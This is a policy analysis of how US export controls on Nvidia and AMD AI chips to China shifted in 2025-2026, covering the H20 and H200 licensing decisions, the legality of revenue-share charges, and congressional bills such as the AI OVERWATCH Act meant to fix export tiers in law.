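Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and then agreed to consider licenses for a chip almost seven times as powerful. This happened without a new law or a change of president, so it is a good test of how long a tier lasts when officials can change it at will. Congress has been trying to limit that power since 2025, and by December 2026 it was close to succeeding.

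### The H20, April to August 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below BIS's October 2023 thresholds so that it could ship the chip to China without a license. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license, citing the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government published no rule, but according to press reports, the requirement covered any chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, a link speed of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000. The new limits covered memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure, and brought back link speed as a criterion.

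Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the license requirement took effect, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July it announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August President Trump confirmed that, in exchange, the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue from the H20 and a similar AMD chip. The license requirement stayed in place, but officials approved applications, so in practice the restriction had lasted about three months.

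Nvidia's H20 sales to China did not recover after the United States allowed them again. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, roughly 1 percent of its H20 sales in the quarter when the United States imposed the license requirement.

### The H200 and the rule of January 15, 2026

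In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. BIS put the decision into its regulations on January 15, 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below its limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of roughly 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000, so BIS evidently chose the products first and set the limits just above them.

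An application gets case-by-case review only if the exporter meets a list of conditions, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register:

- The exports must not delay any American customer's order for the company's advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for Americans.
- China and Macau together may receive no more than half of what the company has shipped to American customers.
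- The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the license application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test samples from every shipment in the United States.

BIS describes the 50 percent cap in numbers of chips in its introduction to the rule, but the binding text uses total TPP. The two measures give the same result for a single chip model. If Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H200s to American customers since the chip's launch, it could send up to 600,000 to China and Macau. The cap also discourages chips made only for China, like the H20, because a chip with no American sales has a cap of zero.

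The condition on weights is striking because BIS was declining to enforce its general control on weights at the time. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models, and the condition, read literally, would stop it from doing so for any model trained on licensed H200s. BIS would find it hard to check compliance from Washington.

The rule makes the 25 percent charge possible without mentioning it. It relaxes the policy only for exports from the United States, so chips that go to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first, and the government collects a 25 percent duty when they arrive. The presumption of denial also still applies to Chinese companies' sites abroad. A Chinese company might therefore get a license for H200s in Shanghai but would probably be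 denied one for its data center in Frankfurt.

### What Nvidia sold

Officials approved far more chips than China received. Licensing records released in November 2026 by Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, show approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 11 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By May none of them had shipped. Tencent was approved for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. If all the chips were as powerful as an H200, the total would be about 17 times what the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years without a special agreement.

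China's government limited H200 imports because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending October 25, 2026. That figure covers the whole Hopper family of chips, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out, though some reports treated all of it as H200 revenue. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved by May.

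On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. The January rule was still in force, so the US government still permitted the sales.

### The arguments over selling

The administration's main argument is that selling older chips slows China's effort to make its own. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials concluded Chinese companies would have less reason to switch to Huawei if they could buy H200s, and that the United States would keep its lead by withholding Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in January that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.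 The government also gets money from each sale.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, replied in a statement published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) that China would use the technology, copy it and then put American companies out of business. Critics also point out that two of the buyers, Tencent and Alibaba, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and that the condition against military use depends heavily on what buyers report about themselves. The 880,000 approved chips would have provided roughly three-quarters as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers rent abroad in clusters suited to frontier training.

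Beijing's response weakens part of each side's case. A government determined to build its own chip industry will not let its companies depend on Nvidia, so the sales could not have slowed that industry much. Most of the licensed H200s never arrived, so they did not greatly strengthen Chinese AI as critics had feared. A defender of the policy could add that the H20 affair had taught Chinese buyers not to rely on American permission. If so, changing the rules so often caused part of the policy's failure.

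### Whether the government may charge for a license

ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In August 2025 a White House spokeswoman said the Commerce Department was still working out whether the 15 percent arrangement was legal.

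The government could make three arguments for the 15 percent charge. The first is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it, so it was a contract and not a tax. The second is that ECRA bans fees for handling an application, which may allow a payment that is a condition of the license itself. The third is that the H20 is made in Taiwan, so a shipment that goes straight to China is not an export from any state.

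The first argument is the weakest because the companies needed a license to ship and had little choice but to agree. The second reads the ban so narrowly that the ban would restrain almost no one. Under that reading, officials could not charge a company $500 to review its application but could charge it billions to approve it. The Supreme Court also considers how the government calculates a charge. In 1998 it struck down a harbor tax on exported cargo because the tax depended on the cargo's value and not on the harbor services the exporter used. A charge of 15 percent of revenue has the same problem. The argument about Taiwan is better, and no Supreme Court decision clearly rejects it.

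The 25 percent charge on the H200 has a firmer legal basis because the government collects it as a tariff, and Congress has let the President tax imports for national security reasons since 1962. Critics can answer that these chips enter the country only to be exported again. Customs law ordinarily refunds nearly all of the duty on re-exported goods, so a duty the government keeps works like an export tax collected early. Routing the chips through the United States also weakens the argument about Taiwan, because the chips now leave from an American state.

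Nvidia and AMD are the obvious companies to challenge the charge in court, and they could do so because ECRA's exemption from ordinary court review does not block constitutional claims. But both wanted the sales more than they objected to the charge, and a lawsuit would have put their licenses at risk.

Whatever the courts decide about the duty, it also gives the government a financial reason to approve licenses that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. If the duty applied to the full price, $2.4 billion of sales would bring in about $600 million.

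### How Congress can hold officials to a tier

Congress can write a tier into law, as it did with satellites in 1998, and officials must then apply it until Congress changes the law. It can also leave decisions to officials but require them to notify Congress and wait before acting. Or it can create a fast procedure for blocking individual licenses.

Under a 1976 law, the President must notify Congress of large arms sales, usually 30 days in advance. At first, the two houses could stop a sale by passing a resolution that did not need the President's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional, and Congress switched to joint resolutions, which the President can veto. A president will normally veto a resolution against a sale he has proposed, so opponents usually need two-thirds of each house to stop it.

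Congress has never blocked a sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto of a resolution against missiles for Saudi Arabia. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions on sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress has more influence before the formal notice, when administrations usually consult the committees' leaders, and those leaders have delayed sales for months.

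The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply the same process to chip licenses, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The table compares the arms sales process with the bill as introduced in the House (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) and the Senate (U.S. Senate, 2026).

| | Arms sales | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions Congress hears about | Sales above set dollar values | Every license for a listed chip to China or another country of concern | The same |
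| Wait | Usually 30 days, 15 for close allies | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Fast procedure for blocking | Joint resolution | Joint resolution, enacted within the 30 days | None |
| President's way around the wait | Declaring an emergency | None | None |
| Ban on the strongest chips | None | Temporary, as part of a halt to all licenses | Lasting |

The blocking procedure in the House bill gives Congress little time to stop a sale, because a joint resolution has to become law within 30 days. The President can hold a bill for ten days, not counting Sundays, before he signs or vetoes it, so both houses would have to pass the resolution by about the 18th day to be sure of a decision in time. If he vetoed it at the end of that period, they would have almost no time to override him. Congress could pass an ordinary law later, but the chips might have left the country by then.

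Conservative critics of the bill included the activist Laura Loomer, who warned that it would give Congress a veto and that a Democratic House could use it to "greenlight" sales to China, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The bill would let Congress block licenses but not grant them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post making the narrower complaint that the bill aimed to limit Trump's authority, which was what its supporters intended. Mast called the criticism Nvidia's "lobbying talking points".

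Advance notice to Congress would probably matter more than the power to block sales. BIS expected its January rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year, and Congress can't debate a resolution on each of them. But Commerce would have to send the committees every application it meant to approve, with the quantity, the buyer and the reasons. The committees would have learned before the approval, instead of months later, that Tencent was about to get 150,000 chips. Officials who expect an argument about one buyer may also choose another buyer.

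A mandatory waiting period would not stop a determined administration from loosening controls. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 required presidents to justify to Congress each increase in the speed limits for computer exports, then wait 180 days. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. Clinton and Bush still raised the limits several times.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

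Supporters of chip controls have used the defense authorization act to pursue them because Congress passes it every year and presidents rarely veto it. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The measure would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China and other embargoed countries. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in December, according to the legal analysis site Lawfare.

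A weaker form of the idea survived in the January rule's conditions on American supply. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who sponsored the bill, credits it for those conditions. Congress therefore influenced the tier without passing a law, but BIS can remove the conditions at any time.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would instead give officials more power. Commerce could require a license for remote use of controlled items that it judged to be a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The act would give BIS's November rule on rented computing a stronger legal basis, but the next administration could still drop that rule.

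Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump's announcement on the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. In July, Banks got a version into the Senate's defense bill that would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. For weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or reach unauthorized remote users. His office described the measure as writing Trump's own policy into law (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House's defense bill had no such provisions.

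Nvidia and AMD asked the administration in September to get the chip provisions removed or changed, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They argued that broad limits would speed up China's development of its own chips. A similar campaign had worked in 2025, but in late October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was working for China. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing denies that it tried to spy on him. Members of both parties cited the case as a reason to pass the bills, much as a scandal helped move satellites back to the Munitions List in 1998.

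On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed to agree to put three chip bills in the final defense act, as Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported. The three are:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act**, which would block exports of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
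- **The Chip Security Act**, under which exported AI chips would need some means of tracking their location or checking stocks. Chipmakers had called this untested and perhaps impossible. Three days before Scott's decision, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install location software.
- **The MATCH Act**, which aims to stop allied companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from selling China tools for making advanced chips. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then apply American controls to foreign companies. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing tools already in China, so companies can now ask for permission.

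Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, and the main uncertainty is the length of the Blackwell ban. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act as banning sales of the most advanced chips permanently, while Eastland reports a minimum of 18 months. Both houses still have to pass the defense act and Trump has to sign it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had added some of the remote-access language but had not endorsed the bills by early November.

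### Would a tier set by law last longer?

An 18-month ban would outlast the H20 restriction by more than a year. It would also be harder to undo, because officials could not reverse it by approving applications or writing another letter. But the introduced bills set only a minimum for what Commerce must control. Commerce could still refuse licenses for weaker chips under its existing powers, so sudden tightening like the H20 decision would remain possible.

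A law also depends on the administration to carry it out. Trump declined for about a year to enforce a 2024 law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Courts might not help much with the chip law either, because both introduced versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act insert the new section into the part of ECRA that Congress exempted from ordinary court review. A competitor could not easily challenge a certification as baseless. Enforcement would depend mainly on the committees, which have more reason to press a president of the other party.

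Thresholds written into a statute become outdated. The Senate's April bill would ban any data-center chip first sold after January 1, 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. This would stop Nvidia from designing new chips to fit just under the main limit. But in 2028 it would ban a new chip with a TPP of 5,000 while officials could still license the H200, which is three times as powerful. BIS could not adjust the figures until 24 months after the administration sent Congress a strategy on AI competition. The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could keep the figures fixed by not submitting one.

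China's ability to make its own chips is the better test of whether a limit is out of date. In September 2025 Huawei published a schedule for its next AI chips. By its figures, the chip due in late 2027 would have a TPP of about 16,000, roughly equal to the H200, and the one due in late 2028 would reach about 32,000. If Huawei keeps to the schedule and can make the chips in large numbers, an American limit of 21,000 would start to lose its purpose around the end of 2028. An 18-month ban starting in December 2026 would end before then, in June 2028, but a permanent ban with fixed figures would probably stay in force after losing its purpose, as the satellite law did.

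A drawback of an expiry date is that it returns the decision to the President. Congress could instead keep the ban until Chinese companies sell comparable chips in quantity. Both introduced bills already order an intelligence assessment of how many advanced chips China produces, which the government could use to judge whether that condition is met. The assessment would be an estimate, though, and an administration that wanted to allow sales would benefit from a high one. Requiring the Director of National Intelligence, rather than the Commerce Secretary, to sign the finding would reduce the risk of an inflated estimate.
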